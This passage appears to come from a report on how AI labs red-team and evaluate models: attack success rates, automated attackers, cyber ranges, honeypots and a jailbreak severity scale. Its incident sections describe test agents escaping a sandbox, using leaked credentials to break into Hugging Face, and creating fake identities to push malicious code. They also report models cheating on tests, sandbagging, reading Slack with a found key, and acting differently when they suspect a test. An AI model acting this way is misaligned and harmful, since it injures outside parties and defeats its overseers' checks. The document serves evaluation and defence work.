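A held-out attacker from the same lab isn't fully independent, either. Its builders probably share ideas with the people who built the training attackers, and they may start from similar models. The held-out attacker also loses value with use, because if the lab changes its training every time the attacker finds something, the model gradually learns from it too, though less directly.

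### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The chance that at least one attack succeeds is one minus the chance that every attempt fails. A model that resists 99% of attacks has a 63% chance of being broken at least once in 100 independent attempts.

This formula helps with Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. The benchmark uses 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's public contests, meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money without permission. The figures mentioned earlier, 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, are Gray Swan's estimates of the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. OpenAI says Astra had its safeguards on.

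Working backwards from 15 attempts to one gives

*p* = 1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.6% for Astra

*p* = 1 − (1 − 0.270)^(1/15) ≈ 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol

The same model can have a reported attack success rate of 8.5% or 0.6%, depending on the number of attempts. A company or a critic could quote whichever figure suits them, so neither means much unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

By the same formula, a 0.6% success rate per attempt gives about a 45% chance that at least one of 100 attempts against Astra succeeds. But this assumes every scenario is equally hard, which is very unlikely. Gray Swan's figure is an average over many different harmful actions, some of which are presumably much easier to cause than others.

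Suppose instead that 90% of the scenarios are completely safe, and that in the other 10% each attempt works about 12% of the time. After 15 attempts, an attacker would break 85% of the weak scenarios, which is 8.5% of the total, as reported. But the average success rate on a single attempt would be 1.2%, twice the figure above. After 100 attempts, the attacker would break nearly all of the weak scenarios and none of the others, so the total would level off at 10% instead of reaching 45%.

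More generally, if scenarios differ in difficulty but repeated attempts on each are independent, Astra's average single-attempt rate is at least 0.6%, and its rate after 100 attempts is between 8.5% and 45%. It would be 8.5% if every breakable scenario had broken within the first 15 attempts. The difference matters for defense because a lab can find and fix failures concentrated in a few scenarios, but if they are spread evenly, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed in any scenario.

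Independence can also fail because attempts resemble each other, as with the re-encoded prompts in portfolio projects. An adaptive attacker causes the opposite problem because it learns from each failure. Its twentieth attempt may be much better than its first, and then even the 45% is no longer an upper limit. Gray Swan's benchmark replays saved attacks, so it can't measure this kind of learning.

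The benchmark is still a useful check on OpenAI's own numbers, because contest participants found its attacks. In OpenAI's automated test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for what was presumably GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the failure rate per attempt fell by a factor of about 3.5, assuming attempts are independent. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different scenarios. But we would expect a model trained against GPT-Red to improve most on tests that come from GPT-Red, so the smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how Astra would do against outside attackers.

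### Anthropic's attacker and Google's

Anthropic built its automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7, which wouldn't refuse to write attacks. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task, and when the filters blocked a conversation, it could go back to the point just before the block and try another route. It got Claude Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5.

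Most of the difference probably comes from Fable 5's stricter filters, since it is the most capable of the three. (Opus 4.8 presumably had its usual safeguards in this test, and not the stronger ones that Anthropic put on it for outside testers.)

Anthropic's 5% measures something different from the public bounty figure in the previous section, where two attempts in 100,000 succeeded. The bounty figure is the share of attempts that succeeded, and many of those attempts were brief. Anthropic's figure is the share of tasks completed after as many as 400 turns on each, so an attacker could fail hundreds of times on a task, succeed once, and have it count as completed.

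The result has two weaknesses. The attacker, Opus 4.7, is less capable than its target, Fable 5, and an attacker built from a stronger model might get further. Anthropic had also chosen tasks that models like Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so the attacker may have been able to do the work itself. It could have done the difficult parts and left Fable 5 only the easy ones. Successes by an automated attacker, like those in the bounty, need to be checked to confirm that the target did the key work. Otherwise the score will partly measure the attacker's own ability.

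Google DeepMind described its automated attacks on Gemini in a May 2025 paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The attacks run continuously against successive versions of Gemini and hide instructions in the data it reads, designed to make it reveal a user's private information. Several defences that worked well against fixed attacks were much less effective against attacks that adapted to them. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks to ignore the hidden instructions and carry on with the user's request. The paper predates Gemini 3 and 4, so it's better evidence about Google's method than about its current models.

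Newer evidence on Gemini comes from outside the company, though it concerns jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker must spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

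This doesn't prove that Google's automated attackers are poor. They may have been targeting something else, or they may have found the weakness and Google didn't fix it. "Held" can only mean that the models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, since the UK's AI Security Institute got answers to single questions from Fable 5 within hours. But stating an attack budget as a price is helpful, because a reader can judge whether $300 would stop anyone much more easily than whether 15 attempts would.

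### When a newer model resists less

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the drop in jailbreak resistance OpenAI found in GPT-6.2 affected both Astra and Sol. OpenAI responded by making both models refuse more high-risk requests. In his review of the system card, thezvi praises OpenAI for reporting the problem plainly but considers it only partly mitigated.

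A model that refuses more requests gains a safety margin, because an attacker has to push it further before it will do something dangerous, but it isn't necessarily harder to fool. It is also less useful to legitimate users. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter limits get in the way of some honest security research and that both models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work. When it introduced GPT-Red in July, OpenAI had warned that a model which does less is naturally harder to attack, and that this isn't useful robustness. Any later improvement in GPT-6.2's jailbreak scores could therefore come partly from the model refusing more.

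The regression is a good argument for automated attackers, though it also reflects poorly on the training behind them. Each time a lab changes a model, software can quickly rerun months of old attacks that people couldn't repeat every time, and then look for new ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra became much better at resisting another kind of attack, in which a rival developer tries to extract a model's private reasoning and use it to train its own model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test in which adaptive automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier exchange. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Within eleven weeks, OpenAI's leading model got worse at resisting one kind of attack and far better at resisting another, so a claim that a model is "more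 robust" needs to specify the kind of attack.

The average success rate is a sensible measure here because an attacker who wants to train a model needs thousands of successes. To collect 10,000 pieces of reasoning, the attacker would need about 18,500 attempts at a success rate of 54.0% and five million at 0.2%. Five million attempts would be expensive, and OpenAI would probably notice them. The average can mislead for jailbreaks, where an attacker may need only one success to get a dangerous answer.

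### What one person can copy

Much of this set-up works on a small scale. With public tools such as PyRIT, a builder can connect an open-weight attacker model to a small test assistant and let the attacker adapt over many turns. Prompt injection is a good subject because the builder can plant a fake secret in the assistant's files and write a few lines of code to check whether it leaked. This check avoids most of the judge errors found in jailbreak projects, and nobody has to produce dangerous content.

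A builder who wants to test a filter can hold out an attacker with little extra work, by tuning the filter against attacks from one model and then measuring it once against attacks from a different model, or from a friend who hasn't seen the filter. The write-up should give both scores, because a filter that blocks 95% of the familiar attacks and 50% of the new ones would be a more interesting finding than either number alone.

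A project can just as easily report its attack budget. Instead of one attack success rate, it can give the share of scenarios broken after one, five and 15 attempts, with the cost of each. The builder should calculate the uncertainty from the number of scenarios, not the number of attacks. For example, if a project makes 15 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and all 600 fail, the sample size is still 40, so the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that 15 attempts would break is about 7%. Every successful attack is worth saving, because rerunning it after each change to the assistant shows whether a fix has lasted.

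The attacker is much harder to copy. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that criminals can't use the attack skills it trained into the model, and Anthropic doesn't sell a helpful-only Claude. Public versions of the strongest models may refuse to write attacks, which leaves most builders with a weaker open-weight model. If that model fails to break a target, the target may be robust or the attacker may be too weak. To get some idea of which is true, a builder can first run the same attacker against a target with a known weakness.

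A portfolio project also can't match the scale of OpenAI's training. Someone with a rented graphics processor could run a few rounds of self-play between two small open-weight models and learn how the method works, but couldn't expect the resulting attacker to break leading models. Someone who finds a flaw in a commercial model can only report it, whereas the lab can train on the attack, release a new version and test again.

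The last barrier to doing this outside a lab is limited access to the model. Anthropic's attacker could rewind a blocked conversation any number of times. An outsider who sends hundreds of attacks to a public model sees only the final refusal, pays for every attempt, and may lose their account before their attacker has learned anything.

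## Testing for dangerous abilities and for misbehaviour nobody asked for

Jailbreaks and prompt injections show whether an attacker can get round a model's safeguards. They don't show how much damage the model could do without them, or what it might do wrong when nobody is attacking it. Labs test for both before a release, but portfolio projects seldom do.

### Measuring ability with the safeguards off

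A lab learns little about a model's dangerous capabilities if it tests the model with safeguards on. Fable 5, for example, passes cyber tasks to the older Opus 4.8, so testing it on those tasks would have measured Opus 4.8's abilities. Anthropic tested the unfiltered Mythos 5 instead.

Even without filters, a score is only a minimum, because a model may do better with more time or better tools. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for the stages of an attack that a model completes. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 points in a single attempt, and 10.75 when the test software told it to keep going each time it stopped early. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears.

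The choice of test can matter far more. A lab that ran only CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, would have missed most of the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, but on the Firefox test described earlier, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit about ten times as often. Both models can usually trigger a known flaw, but only Mythos 5 can usually turn one into a full exploit.

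Public tests also become less reliable with age. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so leaked answers can't explain all of its skill.

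Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests the difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

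### Simulated company networks

Breaking into an organisation takes many steps, and a model that can do each one separately may still fail to connect them. To test this, AISI uses cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks built by experts. An agent starts with some access to the network and a goal, such as stealing a particular file. It has to explore, take over a machine, and use what it finds there to reach the next one. AISI records how far it gets.

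| Range | What it simulates | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | A company network with weak security, in 32 steps | Mythos 5 finished 6 of 10 runs |
| Doing Life | A similar network with some basic defences, such as anti-virus software on every machine | No model had finished it by June 2026; the best reached step 21 of 23 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, finished 3 of 10 runs; Mythos 5 finished none |
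| Zero Energy | A company network with strong security and no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra all 11 that ran to completion, and GPT-5.6 Sol none |

AISI concluded from the first three ranges that Mythos 5 could attack a small, weakly defended company network if it already had a foothold there. AISI tested early checkpoints, and it lists several limits. The ranges are small, no defenders respond to the alarms an agent sets off, and the agent doesn't have to choose a victim or find its own way in. A larger computing budget would probably have improved the results, though. Ten runs is also a small sample. With 6 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 26% to 88%. Mythos Preview also finished 6 of 10, but the two models could still differ a lot.

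Zero Energy was meant to be much harder than earlier ranges. Those had a planted route for the agent to find, but here the models had to research the systems, test their own theories and build or repair tools. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in five hours in its fastest run, but its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

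The result has several caveats. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One important Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network also had no cloud login services, real users or old equipment, so it was unlike most companies' networks.

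A misconfigured router also helped the models by letting them pose as machines inside the network. They could therefore skip the outer defences, although they still had no login credentials. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models thus started from "a position of assumed compromise". AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

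Most of these problems don't undermine the comparison between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed every time. It is less clear what the result means for real companies. By the method used earlier for clean results, 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network above 78%. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are only one example of what the model can do to networks in general. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or avoid a capable security team.

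### Judging biology answers

It would be unsafe to test a model by having it help grow a dangerous pathogen, so biology tests rely mostly on questions. OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, such as working out why an experiment failed, and most of its questions for this threat concern troubleshooting. Experts write the questions, and other experts take the test so the AI lab can compare the model's score with theirs.

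SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory problem, followed by four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. On this test, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI uses 31% as a warning level, which is about the score an expert would need to beat four-fifths of the others. Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% if its refusals count as correct.

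Astra did less well on 108 questions that asked it to explain, in its own words, how to fix errors in published laboratory procedures. It scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, which was below the warning level of 54% based on the scores of 19 scientists with PhDs. Astra exceeded the warning level on the other three of OpenAI's four tests of practical skill, but OpenAI thinks two of those may now be too easy to be informative.

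These scores show that Astra knows more than many experts about the problems in the questions, but not that a novice with Astra's help could do the work. OpenAI says that further "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people in a laboratory, could change its conclusion that Astra might give novices meaningful help. Anthropic also relied partly on judgement when it assessed Mythos 5. It decided that the model fell short of its threshold for creating new biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

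### The test that broke into Hugging Face

Testing a model's hacking ability means running a capable attacker on the lab's own computers. In July 2026, such a test went wrong at OpenAI during a run of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other systems. They had no direct internet access but could get software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

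OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

1. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory. By May 26, some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet.
2. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. An alert led staff to the run the next day, but they advised that it didn't need to stop. After an outage, OpenAI took the compromised service offline on July 5. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.
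3. From July 8, agents used another flaw to get back onto the internet. On July 10, one found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents.
4. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that run its live service.
5. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on July 21.

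The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had changed any public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

The agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Impossible tasks seem to have made the cheating much more likely. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed in their notes.

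Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release, and a smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports Marius Hobbhahn's argument for testing models long before release.

OpenAI points out that neither model had the safeguards its customers' versions have. In a test it built afterwards, the model's tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when it had the standing instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. That is reassuring for customers, but it does less to make testing safe, because labs that want to measure a model's full ability will keep switching some safeguards off.

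AISI had its own incident a few days later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs, between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person in charge into approving it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

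Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible, but others behaved this way with correct ones. AISI has since tightened its rules on internet access, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. That makes the test safer but less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up.

### Looking for misbehaviour before it happens

Both incidents came from tests of what models can do. Labs also test what models tend to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

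An automated behavioural audit uses one model to test another. The auditing model plays the user and invents the surroundings, such as emails, files and the results of commands. The tested model works through the scenario, and a judge then looks for problems such as lying or sabotage. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 covered, among other things, whether it misled users and whether it took worrying actions on its own initiative. Anthropic concluded that, overall, Mythos 5 behaves about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 sometimes did reckless or destructive things to finish a user's task, and its internal activations suggested that it recognised these as violations at the time.

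A workplace simulation gives the model tasks in realistic office software. OpenAI's version has vague instructions, confusingly similar files and complicated permissions, but always a safe way to finish the task. GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. Astra's most common failure was making a purchase or payment without permission, at 6.8%. When OpenAI gave the models its rules on when to ask the user first, Sol's overall rate fell to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%. The rules helped Sol much more, probably because Astra's training had already made it careful.

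OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, keeping each conversation up to the last step and having the new model continue from there. Its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key inside a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Only 0.06% of Astra's tasks led to serious flags, so a test with a few hundred tasks would probably have found none.

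The third approach is a honeypot, a planted temptation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second copy of the answer in the systems around the test. Breaking into those systems was forbidden, but only about as hard as solving one of the easier problems. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. (OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48%, perhaps because it uses a different effort setting.) Astra never attacked the target, although it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs and cheating could have greatly improved its results.

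This is good evidence that Astra is less prone than Sol to this particular misbehaviour. OpenAI says its training penalised cheating in general but didn't include honeypots built to match this test. But the test had only two planted services, both in unusually difficult hacking challenges. OpenAI also warns that a zero on this test doesn't show Astra would respect limits elsewhere.

AISI's results show why that warning matters. It put Astra in a simulated hacking challenge where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated everything outside the challenge, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more clearly, Astra attacked them in 2 of 500. Its methods included fake identities and malicious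 contributions to software projects, much like those in AISI's July incident.

AISI reports that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models, although it looked far better than its predecessor on the honeypot, a fairly similar test. A model can learn that one kind of shortcut is forbidden without learning to avoid other kinds, so finding no misbehaviour doesn't mean much until a lab has tested the model with many different temptations.

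### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a possible test, a behavioural audit will make it look safer than it is. A dangerous-capability evaluation would have the same flaw if the model hid its abilities during testing, which researchers call sandbagging.

Astra often mentions that it might be in a test. Apollo Research found such remarks in 50.6% of its samples at Astra's highest effort setting and 41.1% at the second-highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at that second-highest setting. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that, because Astra so often showed awareness of possible testing, low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial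 evidence about Astra in either direction.

More realistic tests reduce models' awareness of being tested but don't eliminate it. In OpenAI's replay of its staff's tasks, Astra showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it was being tested.

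However, these figures cover only what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness was significant and not always stated. Astra also has unusual control over what it writes. When AISI asked models to follow rules about the form of their reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, though nobody had told it to hide anything.

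OpenAI tested sandbagging by telling Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it sandbags by choice. But OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

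A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, since it might attack a target only because it has correctly concluded that the target is fake. AISI says this could explain some of Astra's behaviour in the simulated challenge, where it sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. But AISI notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before they acted outside their permitted limits. Because models can be wrong about this, believing that a target is fake is a poor excuse for attacking it.

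### What an outsider can run

Outsiders can reproduce more of this work than most portfolio projects attempt. AISI offers two free tools: Inspect, a framework for building evaluations, and Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench tests whether agents can break out of a common kind of sandbox. Petri, a tool for automated behavioural audits, is also open-source.

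A small honeypot needs no dangerous content. The builder can give an agent an office task that it can't finish honestly, and leave the answer in a folder that the instructions put off limits. It helps to add a solvable version, to see whether difficulty causes the cheating, and a version without the explicit rule. If the agent stays out of the folder in 60 independent runs, its true rate of cheating in that scenario could still be about 5%, and the builder would learn almost nothing about other scenarios. The builder should also read the transcripts for signs that the agent suspected a test. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the transcripts behind a high score need reading too.

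The July incidents are a good reason to run such a project on a machine with no internet connection and no real passwords. An agent that needs a commercial model has to connect to it, but the builder can block every other connection.

Other tests depend on access that only a lab can give. An outsider can't switch off a commercial model's filters, test it before release or examine its internal activations. Even established evaluators don't always get the access they need. Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. Tests that replay real work require records of it, which few people outside a company have.

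Open-weight models remove some of these barriers, because anyone who runs one can read its reasoning and inspect its internals, with no company filters in the way. They are also fairly close to the best models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that later open models might not match the more recent jumps in ability.

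Money and expertise are harder to replace. A run on the Zero Energy range cost, on average, a few hundred dollars at most, but building the range took AISI five months and help from a specialist security firm. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a single unpublished software flaw for a harder cyber test can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Biology tests need specialists to write the questions, and someone working alone can't safely check dangerous answers.

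## What labs do with the findings, and how they decide to release

After a tester reports a jailbreak, the lab's staff try to reproduce it, because a single success may be a fluke. If it works again, they rate how serious it is, choose and test a fix, and add the attack to the set they rerun against later models. Some risk usually remains, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it or hold the model back.

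### Fixing a weakness and testing the fix

A lab can retrain the model, change the classifiers around it or restrict who may use it. Retraining changes how the model behaves, but it is slow and can make other behavior worse. The lab can replace a classifier without retraining the model, but a stricter one also blocks more harmless requests.

Access rules reduce the number of people who can exploit the weakness but don't remove it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow within days. For GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi quotes OpenAI's plan to offer reduced cybersecurity refusals only to a smaller group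 that it approves separately.

To test a fix, the lab checks that the reported attack and slight variations on it fail. It also has to check that harmless requests still get through. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that it believes are harmless, and calls this its "safety margin". It made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin reduces the effect of a weak jailbreak, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may get answers only to requests that Anthropic was blocking out of caution.

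A lab can narrow the margin as it learns more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that, after an update, the biology classifier triggers on many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Labs can't treat every jailbreak as an emergency, but in June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious one was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic published an early draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, after Fable 5's return in July. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

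The rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
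- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps secret can get zero.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which the rater may raise but not lower. The rater might raise it because a narrow jailbreak has exposed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, or because the lab has no quick way to fix the problem. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, even if the technique is public and anyone could use it.

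Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of programs, which became public in December 2021. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model at that time and gets it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it, so the capability gain would have been large. Breadth might have been zero, since the jailbreak could have worked for only that one flaw. But a rater can raise the level for output such as a hidden flaw in software that companies everywhere relied on, so a critical rating would have been easy to defend.

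If somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same answer, the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains no capability.

This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but a government can't use the scale to judge whether the models on sale are, taken together, too dangerous. The rater compares a jailbroken model with other tools on the market, including other AI models. If three labs release models with similar hacking skills, a jailbreak of any one of them may score low because attackers could use the other two. Attackers as a whole would be better equipped than before, and no single rating would reflect that.

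Ratings also need updating, because a finding becomes less serious as ordinary tools become able to do the same thing, and more serious if someone leaks a secret technique.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Two claims about Fable 5's safeguards appeared within days of its launch on June 9, 2026. The better-known one came from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker with a long record of jailbreaking models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have "liberated" the model by using several AI agents together. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt.

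Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but the classifiers work separately and were still running. The company said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce something truly dangerous.

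The dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. A model's trained refusals are one of its safeguards, so getting past them with prompts is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic used a narrower definition, which also requires the attacker to get past the classifiers and obtain serious help. By that definition, the screenshots prove little unless an expert checks the answers. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's review of its own traffic.

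The second claim had much larger consequences. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order under export-control rules. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

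The best evidence on the reason for the order comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic reported that the government's letter gave no details of the national-security concern, but that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak. In its June 30 account, the company wrote that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Neither statement connects the order to Pliny.

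Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight other models Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, the capability gain was zero, and the finding that led to Fable 5 being taken off the market would rate CJS-0.

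Anthropic proposed the scale during this dispute, and the rule about capability gain clears its own product. The rule is still reasonable, for the reasons the Log4Shell example shows. A better objection is that the model wrote demonstration code. Anthropic describes the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine defensive work that it blocks only as a safety margin. That description fits finding flaws that other tools can find, but Anthropic's list of high-risk activities, which it expects Fable 5's classifiers to block, includes developing exploits. The demonstration code therefore looks like a real failure of the classifiers, although it gave an attacker nothing new.

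To fix it, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the report. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on the technique. CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

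The fix may have improved confidence more than security, because blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities and written the same demonstration. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, days after the model came back, some users complained about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology.

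The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, after nearly three weeks.

Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product. Applying that standard to everyone, the company said, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is hard to dispute, since no lab has shown that it can prevent every narrow jailbreak. The government's position is harder to assess without the letter or the government's own analysis. Officials had a report that Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking skills, and they may not yet have known that much weaker models could do the same things. A shared severity scale would have given both sides a quicker way to check whether weaker models could do them.

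Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, for reporting jailbreaks, and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to warn it promptly of significant jailbreaks.

### The model that OpenAI held back

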